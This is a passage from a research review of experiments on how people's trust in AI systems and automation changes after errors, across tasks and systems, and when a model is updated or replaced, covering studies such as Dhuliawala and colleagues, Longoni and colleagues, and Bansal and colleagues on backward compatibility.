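Experiments with robots give similar but less detailed evidence. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people operated a robot whose reliability dropped at different points in the run. The drops affected trust and when and how often people switched between levels of autonomy. People's trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance, which may mean that they partly blamed or credited themselves. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu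 and colleagues, 2013) measured trust while the robot was running, and found that trust has inertia and that questionnaires given after the run do not show the loss caused by early failures. A weak effect at the end of a session, like the one on Nourani and colleagues' questionnaire, could therefore mean that trust had recovered or that the question came too late to detect the loss.

*The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) used robots to guide people through a navigation task and found that trust fell significantly in the second round after a single failure. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a picture-recognition task with an automated aid, and its failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

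The Beta-Binomial rule predicts this asymmetry, which researchers often describe as a bias. Suppose someone thinks an aid is right 80% of the time and gives that opinion as much weight as 19 observed answers. One more right answer raises her estimate by one percentage point, and one wrong answer lowers it by four. Under this rule, people who think well of a system should change their estimates more after a failure than after a success. An experiment shows a bias only if people react to failures more strongly than the rule predicts.

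### How far trust recovers

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, followed people for much longer after the errors stopped. Their participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The questions were made up, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers and could judge them only by the confidence figure. They decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision and then learned whether they were correct.

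For most of the session, the AI was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence figure was usually higher when it was right. But after ten such questions, one group saw five wrong answers in a row, each with a confidence figure of 70% or more. The AI then went back to normal for the remaining 45 questions. Other groups saw one, three, seven or nine confidently wrong answers, and a control group saw none. Each of these groups had between 27 and 39 people.

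| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct decisions up to question 40 | Correct decisions after question 40 | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
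| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

*Earnings are the average gain per question from question 19 onwards. Figures are from Dhuliawala and colleagues.*

A single bad answer had no clear effect on bets. Five bad answers lowered bets by more than a cent, and more errors did not lower them further. Late in the session, people who had seen five bad answers were betting 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents in the control group, and the gap showed no sign of narrowing.

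Their decisions did recover, and by the last 20 questions they judged the AI correctly 90% of the time, almost as often as the control group. Even the people who saw nine bad answers improved from 72% to 84%. So they had largely relearned how to judge the AI, but they were still reluctant to act on what they had learned. People's choices were also worse than their beliefs in the experiment with the statistical model.

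The reluctance to bet more lowered participants' expected earnings. Wins and losses were the same size, so anyone more likely to be right than wrong would earn the most on average by always betting the full 10 cents. Someone who is right 90% of the time can expect to earn about 4.2 cents a question by betting 5.3 cents, compared with 8 cents by betting the full 10. The control group also bet too little, but by a smaller margin.

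Correct answers given with low confidence also reduced people's bets and earnings. Another 40 people saw five such answers, with confidence figures of only 10–40%. Their bets fell less than those of people who saw confidently wrong answers, but their earnings were nearly as low, at 4.2 cents a question.

The lower bets may not have been irrational caution about the AI. A bet in this game measures how sure someone is of their own decision, which could be that the AI is wrong. Also, a system that has produced five confident errors in a row might do it again, and participants had no reason to think anyone had fixed it. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the effects as long-term, but the average participant finished all 60 questions in under seven minutes.

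### When seeing results increases reliance

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, found that seeing how an AI performed, errors included, made people rely on it more. In two experiments with 1,511 participants in total, people estimated how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Only some participants learned the real outcome after each couple.

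Ahn and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI's estimate as a share of the gap between that estimate and their own first one. Someone who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 60% has moved halfway and scores 0.5. They call this behavioural trust, though it is a measure of reliance. Learning the outcomes raised reliance by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, a modest but reliable increase. Explanations of how the AI reached its estimates had a smaller and less consistent effect.

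Errors still had short-term effects. When following the AI made people's estimate for one couple less accurate than their own first estimate, they relied on it less for the next couple, and their next estimate was also less accurate. People who did not learn the outcomes showed no drop in reliance. But the AI improved estimates more often than it worsened them, and over ten couples the good experiences outweighed the bad ones.

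Seeing results put people off the statistical model but attracted them to the dating AI, possibly because people react to the difference between what they see and what they expected. The participants who judged students expected the model to be close enough nearly half the time, but it was close enough only about one time in six. If people expected the dating AI to do worse than 79%, its results would have been a pleasant surprise. The type of choice may also matter, because the people who rejected the statistical model had to take all of its forecasts or none, while those with the dating AI could move part of the way toward its answer. No one has tested these explanations by comparing the two tasks directly. If the first is right, early chatbots did the most harm to the trust of people who had expected a great deal from them.

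When people learned the outcomes, they relied on the AI more on average, but their final estimates clearly improved in only one of the two experiments. Their reactions also became more extreme. The share of revisions that went past the AI's own estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. Some people seem to have learned the wrong lesson from individual results.

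Some apparent effects of errors, such as the drop in updating after obvious mistakes in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, may come from differences between people. In that experiment, 377 participants judged from 160 photographs whether each person was over 21, and could revise their answer after seeing an AI's opinion. The researchers counted an "obvious mistake" when the AI contradicted a participant who was at least 90% sure and who then hardly changed their answer. On the photograph after an obvious mistake, participants revised their answer 11% of the time, compared with 22% after other photographs.

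But people who generally ignore the AI will produce more of these events and also tend to ignore it on the next photograph. Once the researchers accounted for the round, the kind of advice and stable differences between participants, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to less than one and was no longer statistically significant. One of their other two measures, how far people moved towards the advice, still dropped slightly.

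This result is a reason for caution about studies that compare people who remember early AI errors with people who don't, because sceptics may notice and remember more errors. It is weaker evidence that errors have no effect. The participants never learned the right answers, and since the AI was right more often than they were (76% of the time against 62%), some of its "mistakes" were good advice. The analysis also covered only the effect on the next photograph. If an early mistake made someone ignore the AI for the rest of the session, accounting for stable differences between people would hide part of that effect.

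### Failures in operator training

In control rooms, the usual worry is that operators trust automation too much. Researchers there use "complacency" to mean checking an automated system less than one should. Complacency can lead to omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which the operator follows a wrong recommendation.

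Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing failures protects people. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with help from a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the system miss faults, while the others were only told that it might fail.

Training in which the system missed faults protected participants only against that kind of failure. They later checked more carefully for problems the system had not flagged and made fewer omission errors, but they were no more careful about its diagnoses and made as many commission errors as the other participants.

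This result only partly fits the case of the librarian's outdated check. Experiencing failures was of limited use to participants, but it didn't make them measurably worse than the others at catching wrong diagnoses. Early flaws would have made the librarian worse at catching false summaries only if her habit of checking references replaced other checks or gave her false confidence. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

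Warning the comparison group that the system might fail worked less well than letting other participants see it fail. Chatbots' warnings about possible mistakes resemble the weaker treatment, so a user who has only read such a warning may check answers less than one who has found an invented reference.

Reliable systems cause complacency partly because attention is limited. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, people become complacent when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Busy people easily skip a check that almost never finds anything. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. When a system is reliable, practice mostly gives people more experience of cases where checking would have found nothing.

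People can also go a long time without seeing any error. If a system gets 2% of its answers wrong, independently of one another, about 36% of users will see no error in their first 50 answers, even if they check every one. If it gets 30% wrong, fewer than 3% will see no error in their first ten. Someone who starts with a much improved chatbot may therefore have no experience of chatbot errors to draw on, while someone who started in 2023 probably has plenty, provided they checked the answers.

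Users are often right to check less when a system improves. If checking a reference takes a minute and missing a false one wastes an hour, checking saves time only when more than one reference in 60 is false. A user whose chatbot now gets one in a hundred wrong would do better to stop checking, at least when the stakes are low. Keeping her old habit of checking helps when an error would do serious harm, or when errors are more common than she would guess from the answers she has seen.

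The review also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is slightly at odds with the drop in omission errors among people who had experienced missed faults. Both findings can be true if experiencing failures reduces some errors without removing the tendency behind them, which is consistent with the unchanged rate of commission errors. Early flaws therefore probably protect people only partly, and mainly against errors like the ones they saw.

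### One system and one short session

In nearly all of these experiments, participants judged the same system that had made the errors, and in most of them the system was no better afterwards. The statistical model that people rejected was exactly as accurate as it had been when they watched it. They were right to expect more errors from it, but they made a mistake in choosing a worse forecaster instead. These results show how people respond to an imperfect system, which is only part of what happens when a developer improves a product.

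The insect classifier and the question-answering AI improved partway through, so those experiments are closer to the case of an improving system. But participants had to work out the improvement from the answers alone. Real users may be told about a new version, which could prompt them to discount their old experience. Different experiments are needed to test whether distrust survives an announced change of model or spreads to other systems.

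The sessions were also short, lasting about 20 minutes each for the student forecasts and the insect images and about 40 minutes for the photographs of faces. No participants returned for a later session. Trust that stays low for 45 questions might recover by the next morning, once the irritation has worn off. Distrust might also harden if people remember the glaring errors and forget the many correct answers that followed. Because the researchers decided how many answers everyone saw, participants could not give up on the system early, so the hot stove effect could not occur.

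## Experiments on judging one AI task or system by the failures of another

When a developer replaces the model behind a chatbot, users have to judge a model they have not tried, and much of what they know comes from a different one. In related experiments, people either use a familiar AI for a new kind of task or judge a new AI after learning that another one failed.

### One AI and three kinds of task

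In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju tested what happens when users move from one AI task to another. They gave 240 American adults what looked like a single AI assistant that could find grammatical errors, plan day trips and answer questions about pictures. They scripted its answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures.

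Each person did ten items of each kind, in one of six orders chosen at random, for a total of 7,200 items. For each item, they either answered it themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. Before each task and after each item, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next item right.

People's beliefs at the end of one task predicted their expectations at the start of the next. A final belief 10 points higher was associated with a starting belief about 3 points higher in the main analysis and about 4 points higher in a simpler one.

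This correlation probably overstates how much people took from the previous task. Some people are optimistic about AI whatever they see, so they give high numbers at the end of one task and again at the start of the next. When a check in the paper's appendix compares each person only with themselves, the link shrinks to 0.4 points for every 10, which could easily be chance. But that check probably understates the link, because it has only two observations per person. Someone who happens to start the second task with a high number will tend to end it with one too, and will then seem to fall back in the third, which pushes the estimate down.

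Another appendix analysis uses the random order of the tasks, so differences in optimism can't explain the effect of the AI's previous accuracy. Each extra 10 points of accuracy on the previous task raised people's starting belief about the next one by 0.9 points. By that estimate, people who had just seen the AI get nine out of ten right expected only about 5 points more from it on the next task than people who had just seen it get three out of ten right. The true effect may be somewhat larger, since half of the data come from the third task, when everyone had seen the AI do both of the others.

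This effect is still small. Participants also rated their general trust in automation on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, and each extra point was associated with a starting belief about 8 points higher. A modest difference in general trust therefore mattered more than whether the AI was bad or very good.

The effect on reliance was probably small too. When people's belief that the AI was accurate was 10 points higher, their odds of letting it answer were roughly 20% higher, so a gap of 5 points would change the odds by about 10%.

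### How much carry-over is reasonable

Because the same AI did all three tasks, some carry-over is reasonable, although the researchers count all of it as bias. How much a user should infer from one task about the next depends on how closely accuracy on the two is related. Suppose AI systems vary about equally in accuracy on two tasks, and the correlation between the two is 0.3. An AI that does 10 points better than expected on one task should be about 3 points better than expected on the other. The carry-over in the main analysis would therefore be about right for someone who thinks AI abilities are weakly related, and too small for someone who thinks they are strongly related. Ignoring the earlier task is best only if the correlation is zero. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) describes it as a largely open question whether some AI systems are consistently better than others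 across all tasks.

Participants also seem to have had little idea which task the AI would do best, so its record so far was one of the few guides they had. After accounting for their previous beliefs, their starting expectations for the three tasks differed by less than 3 points, while the AI's accuracy differed by 60 points.

Judging an AI by its performance on an earlier task can be reasonable and still produce a wrong belief. Participants who went straight from the grammar task to the picture task had good reason to doubt an AI that was about to get 90% right. It would be a mistake to give the earlier evidence more weight than the similarity between the tasks justifies, or to keep doubting the AI once its new answers start to come in.

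### Reports that do not move

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026) reanalysed the data behind the finding that participants updated at about half the rate the Beta-Binomial rule prescribes. Participants' stated beliefs did not change at all after 67.3% of the items and changed by less than five points after another 9%, so the slow rate does not mean that everyone learns cautiously.

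The researchers measured updating with a slope, where 1 means that people change their stated beliefs as much as the rule prescribes and 0 means that they don't respond. The slope was 0.494 across all reports but 0.949 among reports that changed. The average was about one half because many reports didn't change, while a smaller number changed by about as much as the rule prescribes.

If everyone learns at half speed, everyone who keeps using an improved chatbot will eventually come to trust it. But if some people learn at full speed and others don't learn at all, more experience will quickly correct outdated distrust in the first group without changing it in the second.

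There are signs of such a split. Biswas and colleagues compared 13 simple models of how each person's reports changed during a task. A flat line, meaning no change, fit best in all three tasks for 42 of the 240 participants and in none of the tasks for 125. This sorting is rough, because in simulations the method correctly identified people who never updated only 60% of the time.

Some participants never changed their estimate within any task, even though their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points. Among the other participants, the average error fell from 30.5 points at the start of a task to 21.1 at the end. The AI's answers had contradicted both groups' beliefs by about the same amount.

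However, people's beliefs may change even when their reported estimates do not. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, gives that opinion as much weight as 39 observed answers, and reports her estimate only in multiples of ten. If the AI then gives six right answers in a row, each one raises her actual estimate by a percentage point or less, taking it from 60% to just over 65%. Her reports stay at 60% for the first five answers and jump to 70% after the sixth. Her beliefs follow the Beta-Binomial rule exactly, but her first five reports look like a failure to learn and her sixth looks like a huge overreaction. People may also have repeated the same estimate because they were tired of answering the same question, or because they had little reason to report a small change.

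The same example shows why the slope of 0.949 doesn't prove that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all. Selecting only the reports that changed also selects the large changes, so the slope would rise even if everyone learned slowly. Biswas and colleagues make this point and treat the figure as a description of the reports.

People were more likely to change their reports when the AI's answer surprised them. The odds of a change were almost four times as high when the result completely contradicted a person's belief as when it perfectly matched that belief. This could make it hard for people to fully correct an outdated belief. Someone who has come to think a chatbot is right 80% of the time won't be very surprised by a right answer, so she may keep saying 80% even if it is now right 95% of the time.

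### When a different system fails

When a new version of a chatbot comes out, users have to decide how far the old version's record applies to it. *Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, reports 13 studies of this kind of judgement, with 3,724 participants. Participants read about a failure and then judged how likely another system was to fail, without using any AI system themselves.

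In one study, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make mistakes when calculating benefits in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The other studies, including one with people who worked or had trained in technology, found similar gaps, mostly between half a point and a full point.

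Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as similar to one another, which would make one system's failure more informative about the others. Participants rated algorithms doing this kind of work as more alike than people doing it (5.60 versus 4.46 out of 7). Participants' scores on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms made no clear difference.

Everyone who rated an algorithm in these studies had first read about a failure, so the results don't show how much the story changed anyone's opinion. People might have expected more mistakes from algorithms anyway. Two of the studies partly account for this because all participants were told that 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations are wrong on average, and the gap remained.

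In one of those two studies, some participants were also told that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 that participants in the same condition gave a person. A general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite that information, so the drop is good evidence that people generalise because the systems seem alike. However, the wording strongly implied that the first algorithm was no guide to the second.

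The studies also can't show how wrong people were, because the second algorithm had no error rate to compare with their ratings. Longoni and colleagues point out that American agencies buy or build their systems separately, so the systems probably differ more than people assume. Such judgments could lead people to forgo benefits they need. In a hypothetical scenario, people who had read about an algorithm's failure said they were less likely to apply for disability benefits if an algorithm calculated them.

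Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that people generalise AI errors more widely than human errors, in the four experiments of *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. But they attribute the effect to a different belief, that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. This is similar to the view of the participants who thought people were better than a statistical model at learning from mistakes. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. If people distrust a new chatbot because they think all chatbots are alike, explaining how it differs from the old one should help. If they think AI never learns, showing them an old error that the new version no longer makes might help more.

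Distrust may also spread between algorithms that do unrelated work. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) had people use algorithms for several tasks to see whether one algorithm's poor performance would make them less willing to use the others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports that it did, because it lowered "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly people's confidence in what they and AI can achieve together. If that is right, telling people that a new system is more accurate might not be enough to win their trust, because some of them have lost confidence in working with AI at all.

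People generalise from bad behaviour as well as from mistakes. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* also describes an experiment by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), *The AI Double Standard*, in which people saw one AI act harmfully in a simulated task. Afterwards they distrusted AI systems in general and had more moral concerns about them. Participants generalised less from one person's harmful act to other people. The experiment concerned morality, not accuracy, so it bears only indirectly on whether people can judge when a new system is right. But someone might avoid an accurate system because an earlier one behaved badly, and evidence of better accuracy would not address that concern.

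### Which answers people generalise from

Experiments with a single failure don't show how far its influence spreads. To find out, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* For each judgement, a person estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics, literature and logic puzzles.

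For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their estimates. Seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy, for example, should have little effect on whether people trust it with arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used more of those. For random pairs, this small model predicted that people would change their estimates 46% of the time on average after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably higher than the rates in everyday use because the training data contained so many influential pairs.

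This seems to conflict with the broad distrust that Longoni and colleagues found, but their participants judged a different system doing the same job, whereas Vafa and colleagues mostly asked about different subjects. The task a system failed at may matter more than which system failed. The small carry-over from grammar to trips and pictures fits this explanation, although the experiment with unrelated algorithms suggests the opposite. If the task does matter more, a person who caught a chatbot inventing references in 2023 would mainly distrust the references of later chatbots, and might be willing to let them translate a letter.

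Generalising from right answers can also make a more capable model perform worse in practice than a less capable one. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. If users conclude that the stronger model is good at all mathematics and ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong. Users who ask the weaker model only arithmetic questions will see no errors.

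Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models for this problem, using their trained model to predict what people would expect. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For a user who wants to be 99% sure, GPT-4 matched them worst, at 0.379, though the other models scored only slightly higher, between 0.381 and 0.392. The exact ranking means little for current models because the ones tested are now old, but the result shows how greater ability can lead cautious users to expect too much.

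### Mistakes on tasks that people find easy

People may draw such mistaken conclusions because they assume that tasks are as hard for AI as they are for people. Dreyfuss and Raux call this assumption "human projection". A person who fails an easy sum is probably bad at mathematics, so people take an AI's failure at an easy sum as strong evidence that it is bad at mathematics too. They also take its success at a hard problem as strong evidence that it can solve easy ones.

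Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and did about equally well on problems that people found easy and hard. But participants expected it to do worse on the hard ones, though their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as they did for another person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

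Some people kept making this mistake after a lot of practice. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and saw the result of each choice. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while the humans were right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. The best strategy was to choose humans for easy problems and the AI for hard ones.

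When the AI had a name and other human-like features, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem, and 55% found the best strategy. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% ended up choosing it for both kinds, and 73% found the best strategy. The mistake had a fairly small effect here, since using the AI for ten problems of each kind would give about 13 right answers, compared with about 14 for the best strategy and 10 for using only humans.

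Dreyfuss and Raux then ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Dewey is usually accurate but sometimes misunderstands a question. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be as useless as a recommendation for a brand of baby food, but the baby food answer would be much stranger because it isn't about car seats at all.

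The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents some of Dewey's real mistakes. One group saw mistakes that a person might plausibly make, and the other saw stranger ones. Both groups saw answers to the same questions, worded slightly differently, and other parents had rated all of these answers as equally useless. Trust fell 75% more in the group that saw the stranger mistakes. When offered a link to either Dewey or some parenting articles, 39% of that group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% of the group that saw the stranger mistakes later used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the other group, but these percentages represent about 6 and 15 people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

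This could help explain why the flaws of early generators made such an impression. A human illustrator might get the proportions of a hand wrong but would rarely add a sixth finger by accident. Viewers who judged the generator like an illustrator would have concluded that it was hopeless, even if it was already good at light, texture and composition.

A more recent experiment found a weaker effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where a success would earn them $0.50.

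More errors lowered the bids, but the type of diagram the tool had failed on made little difference. The average bid was $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the experiment can't rule out a real difference of three or four cents, which would be more than half as large as the effect of seeing five errors instead of one.

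Failures on simple diagrams did have a slightly larger effect on participants' answers to a questionnaire given before and after the tasks, with items such as "Using AI increases my productivity". So these failures may have made people a little more doubtful about AI in general without making them less willing to pay for this tool.

The two sets of results may differ because participants saw different amounts of evidence. In the main mathematics experiment, they saw one result and had to guess the rest. In the diagram experiment, they saw ten results and a summary, which made it easier to work out what the tool could and couldn't do, so they had less need to compare it with a person. Familiarity with AI may also reduce the effect of failures. An exploratory analysis suggested that failures on simple diagrams had more effect on people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI.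 If that finding holds up, strange early errors would have done the most damage in 2022 and 2023, when few people knew what to expect, and would matter less to those who have followed AI since.

### The missing case of an improved successor

Participants in these experiments saw one AI do different tasks, or judged one state's algorithm after another state's had failed. None of the experiments presented a second system as an improved successor to the first. A successor differs from both cases in ways that could increase or reduce carry-over.

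A new version of a chatbot does the same job as the old one, usually comes from the same developer and often keeps the same name. If people generalise because AI systems seem alike, they should carry over more distrust to the new version than Longoni and colleagues' participants did to an algorithm in another state. But the developer will also say that the new version is better, and in one study, telling people that two algorithms differed was enough to remove the extra distrust of AI. Users may be harder to convince when the claim comes from a company selling the product.

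The news-story design would be easy to adapt to this case. Some participants could read that a state's algorithm had failed and that the state had replaced it with an improved version, while others read only about the improved version. Both groups would estimate the improved version's error rate, then see some of its decisions and estimate again. The difference between the groups' first estimates would show how much distrust remains after the announcement, and their later estimates would show how quickly it fades.

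Dreyfuss and Raux have a mathematical model in which an AI improves over time. It predicts that people who judge AI by human standards of difficulty will adopt it too late, and then use it even for tasks that humans do better. The same person could therefore go from trusting AI too little to trusting it too much, without being well calibrated in between. Their experiments tested how people judge an AI of fixed ability, so this sequence remains a prediction.

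## Studies in which the AI model was replaced

In a few studies, the model changes partway through, as it does when a developer updates a real product. These studies are closer to the situation this report examines than experiments with a single system are. Most of them test whether people notice the change or work better with the new model, and few test whether a bad old model makes people misjudge a good new one.

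### A better model with errors in new places

Replacing a model with a more accurate one can make its users' decisions worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. She still trusts the model on these patients and makes the wrong decision for some of them.

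Bansal and colleagues call an update "locally compatible" with a user if the new model is right in every case where the user trusted the old model and the old model was right. In symbols:

∀x, [m(x) ∧ A(x, h₁(x))] ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))

Here x is a case, m(x) means that the user trusts the AI on that case, and h₁ and h₂ are the old and new models. A(x, u) means that u is the right action for case x.

One study used a game in which online workers decided whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Players could also get the right answer without the AI, but this earned nothing. They could not learn what made a box defective, but they could learn which kinds of boxes the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

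Suppose the AI is wrong about all 20 blue squares and right about the other 80 boxes. A player who has learned this accepts its advice on those 80 and earns $3.20. An update then raises the AI's accuracy to 85%. It now gets every blue square right but is wrong about 15 of the other boxes. If she keeps accepting its advice on the same 80 boxes, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earns only 20 cents. If she knew where the new errors were, she would earn $3.40.

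In the game, each player judged 150 boxes, and for some players the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. Players whose updated AI made new kinds of errors scored lower than players whose AI stayed at 80%, while those whose updated AI made no new errors scored higher. The harmful update disrupted play for a while before performance settled, which fits with players seeing the result of every decision.

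This is good evidence that an outdated mental model can cause over-reliance. The players looked for errors where the old AI had made them, which supports the idea behind the librarian's outdated check. But all the players started with an equally flawed AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether starting with a more flawed one would cause more over-reliance.

A compatible update can still leave people with outdated distrust, because the definition of compatibility covers only the cases where the user trusted the old model. If the update fixes all the errors on blue squares and adds no new ones, the player who still works out every blue square herself earns the same $3.20 as before and misses the extra 80 cents.

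Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues score compatibility as the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also gets right. In the example with 100 boxes, the score is 65/80, or 0.81. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more data were more accurate overall, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.40, the lowest meaning that the new model was wrong in 60% of the cases the old one had got right.

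Developers can reduce this problem by adding a penalty for new errors to the quantity they minimise in training:

L_c = L + λ_c · D

L is the usual penalty for errors, D applies only to cases that the old model got right, and λ_c sets how much those cases matter. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, a modest increase in compatibility caused little loss of accuracy, but a large increase caused more.

### A change of model without notice

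Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice that a model has changed. They recruited 252 people online to identify portraits from the American Civil War. In each of eight searches, participants saw a portrait and a ranked list of similar faces, and looked for other photographs of the same person. One of two Microsoft face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021, produced each list. The researchers chose the model at random for each search and did not tell participants which they had chosen.

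In the researchers' own tests, the new model found 76% of the true matches and the old one found 54%. The new model returned an average of about 20 faces per search, compared with 378 from the old one. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search. To help them decide, the screen showed the number of results, the search time and their own accuracy ratings for both searches.

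Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They said it had changed in 57% of cases where it had and 62% of cases where it had not. If a correct report of a change counts as a hit, d′ is about −0.1, which is essentially no sensitivity. Participants seem to have leaned towards answering "different" whether or not the model had changed, although Mohanty and colleagues describe them as better at identifying changes than at noticing that the model was the same.

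The number of results would have been a much better clue, but it had no detectable effect on people's answers. Search time had no detectable effect either, even though the researchers added delays to some searches. People's answers did depend on how accurate each search had seemed, but Mohanty and colleagues report the direction of this effect inconsistently. In their results, a larger difference in ratings makes people more likely to report a change, but in their methods description, the same coefficient makes them less likely to.

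People rated the new model as more accurate than the old one, giving it an average of 34 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 18. So people can recognise better results without realising that the model has changed. If they also fail to notice changes in everyday products, they will lack one of the best reasons to discount their old experience.

The new model helped participants somewhat. They found 63% of the true matches in its results and 56% in the old model's. When they declared a match, they were right about 81% of the time with either model. Mohanty and colleagues summarise this as no measurable improvement, although the rise from 56% to 63% was statistically significant.

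The real benefit was probably larger, because these percentages leave out matches that the model never retrieved. If the new model retrieved 76% of all true matches and the old one 54%, participants would have found about 48% of all true matches with the new model and 30% with the old one. These estimates are rough because they come from multiplying averages from different measurements.

With the new model, participants also spent about 17 seconds less on each search, scrolled through about 12 fewer results, and had 46% higher odds of calling a face a match. These changes came from the search results themselves, and believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to how people searched.

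Every participant used a random mixture of both models, so nobody had long experience with the old one before using the new one. The results show how hard it can be to notice a replacement, but not whether people who are used to a poor model misjudge its successor.

### Experienced users who could switch back

Mohanty and colleagues' second study involved people who already knew the old model. Civil War Photo Sleuth is a website for identifying portraits from the war. In April 2023, it added the 2021 model alongside the 2017 one, with a button for switching between them. Ten active users each investigated ten photographs over two weeks and kept a diary of which model they found more useful. They knew which model was new but not how it differed.

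The ten participants preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. Seven of them generally favoured the new model, so using a weaker model did not stop them from appreciating a better one. The word "new" may have influenced them, though, and the study had no comparison group of people who had never used the old model.

Some users had sensible reasons to keep the old model. One found a match second on the old model's list that the new model had missed altogether. Another liked searching through a long list in case the right face was far down it. Going back to an older model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone has failed to recognise an improvement.

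The users came up with conflicting theories about how the models worked. One thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another thought the old one used a wider range of features. Two thought the old model gave particular weight to hats. One decided the new model was reading words written on the photographs. Some felt the old model was slower, although both took the same time to return results.

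Such theories could affect what people check. A user who believes the model reads names on photographs might take a matching name as confirmation that the face is right. After two weeks of side-by-side use, these users had no shared or reliable mental model of the new system.

The diary study also resembles a trial period, in which people can try a new version without losing the old one. It suggests that experienced users will explore both versions, but it can't show that a trial period improves calibration. It recorded which model people preferred, not how often their identifications were correct, and everyone had the same chance to switch, so there was no comparison group. The box game suggests that practice would help if users found out whether they were right.

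### Telling people about an update

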